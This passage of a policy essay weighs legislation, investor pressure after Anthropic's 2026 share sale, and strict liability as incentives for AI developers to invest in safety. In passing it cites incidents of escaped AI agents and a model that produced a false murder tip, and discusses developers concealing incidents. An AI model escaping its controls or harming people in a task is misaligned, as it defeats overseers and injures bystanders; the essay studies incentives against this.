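Legislation would avoid the problem, since companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, according to TechTarget. A developer that wants to be more careful but fears losing business has a selfish reason to support such a law, as long as the law also binds its competitors.

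### Do investors fill the gap?

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026 and raised $93.5 billion, the largest such sale on record. A shareholder with a billion dollars in the company has more reason to study its safety practices than most customers do.

Mills (2026) shows in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. It also warned that a serious accident at any leading developer could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, so Anthropic's shareholders could lose money because of a competitor's carelessness.

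Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. The law requires a company to describe what could hurt its investors, so harm to other people counts only if it eventually costs the company money. Harrison Rolfes, the analyst interviewed by Morningstar, considers rogue AI a real investment risk that could hurt shareholders through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and damage to business customers' trust. In most of these cases, someone else has to punish the company first. Investors can add to the pressure from a court or regulator by selling shares before a penalty arrives, but if nobody threatens a penalty, they don't have that reason to sell.

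Investors do have a direct interest in honesty. The research on accounting fraud suggests that a developer that hid a serious incident from shareholders could lose its reputation as well as face a lawsuit. But a company can protect itself by disclosing a risk without reducing it, which may help explain the 69,800 words.

Index funds generally have to hold whatever is in the index, so they cannot threaten to sell. They may still have more reason to care about outsiders, because they own shares in nearly every large company, including the banks and power companies that an AI-assisted cyberattack might hit. Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) cites an estimate that passive funds could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

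Outside shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's seven co-founders, who were given a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally appoints most of the directors. Outside shareholders therefore cannot force Anthropic to be more careful or to cut its safety spending.

There is almost no evidence yet on how Anthropic's share price responds to safety news, because the company's known incidents all came before its shares began trading. The first possible test was on 24 November, when Mills published the report on employees' fears about unreleased models. The shares fell by about 6.5% that day to $81.91, just under their offer price of $83, according to figures from Reuters and *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026). But the shares had already been falling for days in a wider sell-off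 of technology companies. Neither Reuters nor *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) connects the drop with safety, and the analysts they quote mention an inflated offer price and a possible slowdown in building data centres. By 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price, Fortune reported, so any alarm was brief.

Investors could be powerful if they did react. A 1% fall in the value of a $1.5 trillion company costs shareholders $15 billion, at least a thousand times what experts estimated OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. But investors can also push against safety. Dina calculates that Anthropic was worth about 40 times its previous year's sales, which makes sense only if sales keep growing very fast. Delaying a model for more testing would slow that growth, and employees at Anthropic and OpenAI told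 Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

### Would strict liability work?

Kahn notes that strict liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, already applies in many places to owners of dangerous animals such as tigers. Support for applying this rule to AI developers grew in the autumn of 2026, after the run of incidents with escaped agents.

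Strict liability would apply even where customers don't punish unsafe choices. A person injured by an internal model, a downloaded model or a model with a long waiting list could claim damages like anyone else, without having to show that the developer had been careless. Carelessness is very difficult to prove when the developer holds most of the evidence and nobody has settled how much testing is enough.

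Suppose that cutting a model's safety testing from six weeks to one saves a developer $20 million but raises the chance that the model does $10 billion of damage to strangers from 1% to 1.5%. Under strict liability, the cut would raise the developer's expected payments by $50 million, from $100 million to $150 million, so it keeps the six weeks of testing. Now suppose that victims must prove carelessness, and that they have a 10% chance of doing so if the developer cut its testing and no chance if it didn't. The cut then adds only $15 million in expected payments, less than the $20 million it saves, so the developer shortens the testing.

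Strict liability could also lead customers to favor safer developers. A developer that expects to pay more in damages has to charge more, so even a buyer who doesn't care about harm to strangers would have a reason to choose a safer supplier for its lower price.

One objection is that a company cannot pay more than it has. If a developer worth $1.5 trillion had models with a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the expected harm would be $10 billion a year. The developer could lose at most its own value, so its expected loss would be $1.5 billion, and the rule would give it only 15% of the incentive it should have. A start-up with $50 million would have almost no incentive, and no one could sue after a disaster that killed everyone.

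In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that could have turned into something much worse, so that developers pay in advance for disasters they could never afford. In the example, $8.5 billion of expected harm a year is left uncovered, so if the developer had one such smaller incident each year, the court would have to add $8.5 billion to the damages. That figure depends on the 0.1% chance, which nobody knows how to measure. A court that put the chance at 0.01% would award about a tenth as much. Weil also suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, which would help most with start-ups, but there may be no insurer big enough to cover the largest disasters, as Anthropic told its investors.

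Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail the development of open-weight models. A developer that gives a model away would owe damages for whatever strangers did with it, and would have no income from those users to pay with. Supporters can argue that releases that do more harm than good ought not to happen, but strict liability would also hold back models worth releasing, because the developer would pay for all the harm and receive none of the benefit that goes to strangers, such as researchers and small firms who use the models free. Lawmakers could limit strict liability to the most capable models, or divide it between the developer and anyone who removes a model's safeguards.

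Liability would still be hard to enforce against developers in other countries. An American court could order DeepSeek to pay, but it would have trouble collecting, and a rule that only American companies obeyed might move open development abroad. Making the cloud companies that host foreign models share the liability would help, but it wouldn't cover people who run the models on their own machines.

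Kahn also warns that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for a customer's mistakes may prefer to sell the finished service itself, because it could then control how its model is used. For example, it might handle an airline's refund requests directly. The airline might get a safer service, but it would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

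Strict liability removes only the need to prove carelessness, so victims would still have to show which model harmed them. If the false murder tip had sent the Philadelphia police after an innocent person, that person could hardly have sued Anthropic before the company found the incident in its own logs. Strict liability could even make the model harder to identify by giving developers another reason to keep quiet about incidents. It would therefore work better alongside a duty to report them, with penalties for concealment larger than the damages a company could hope to avoid.
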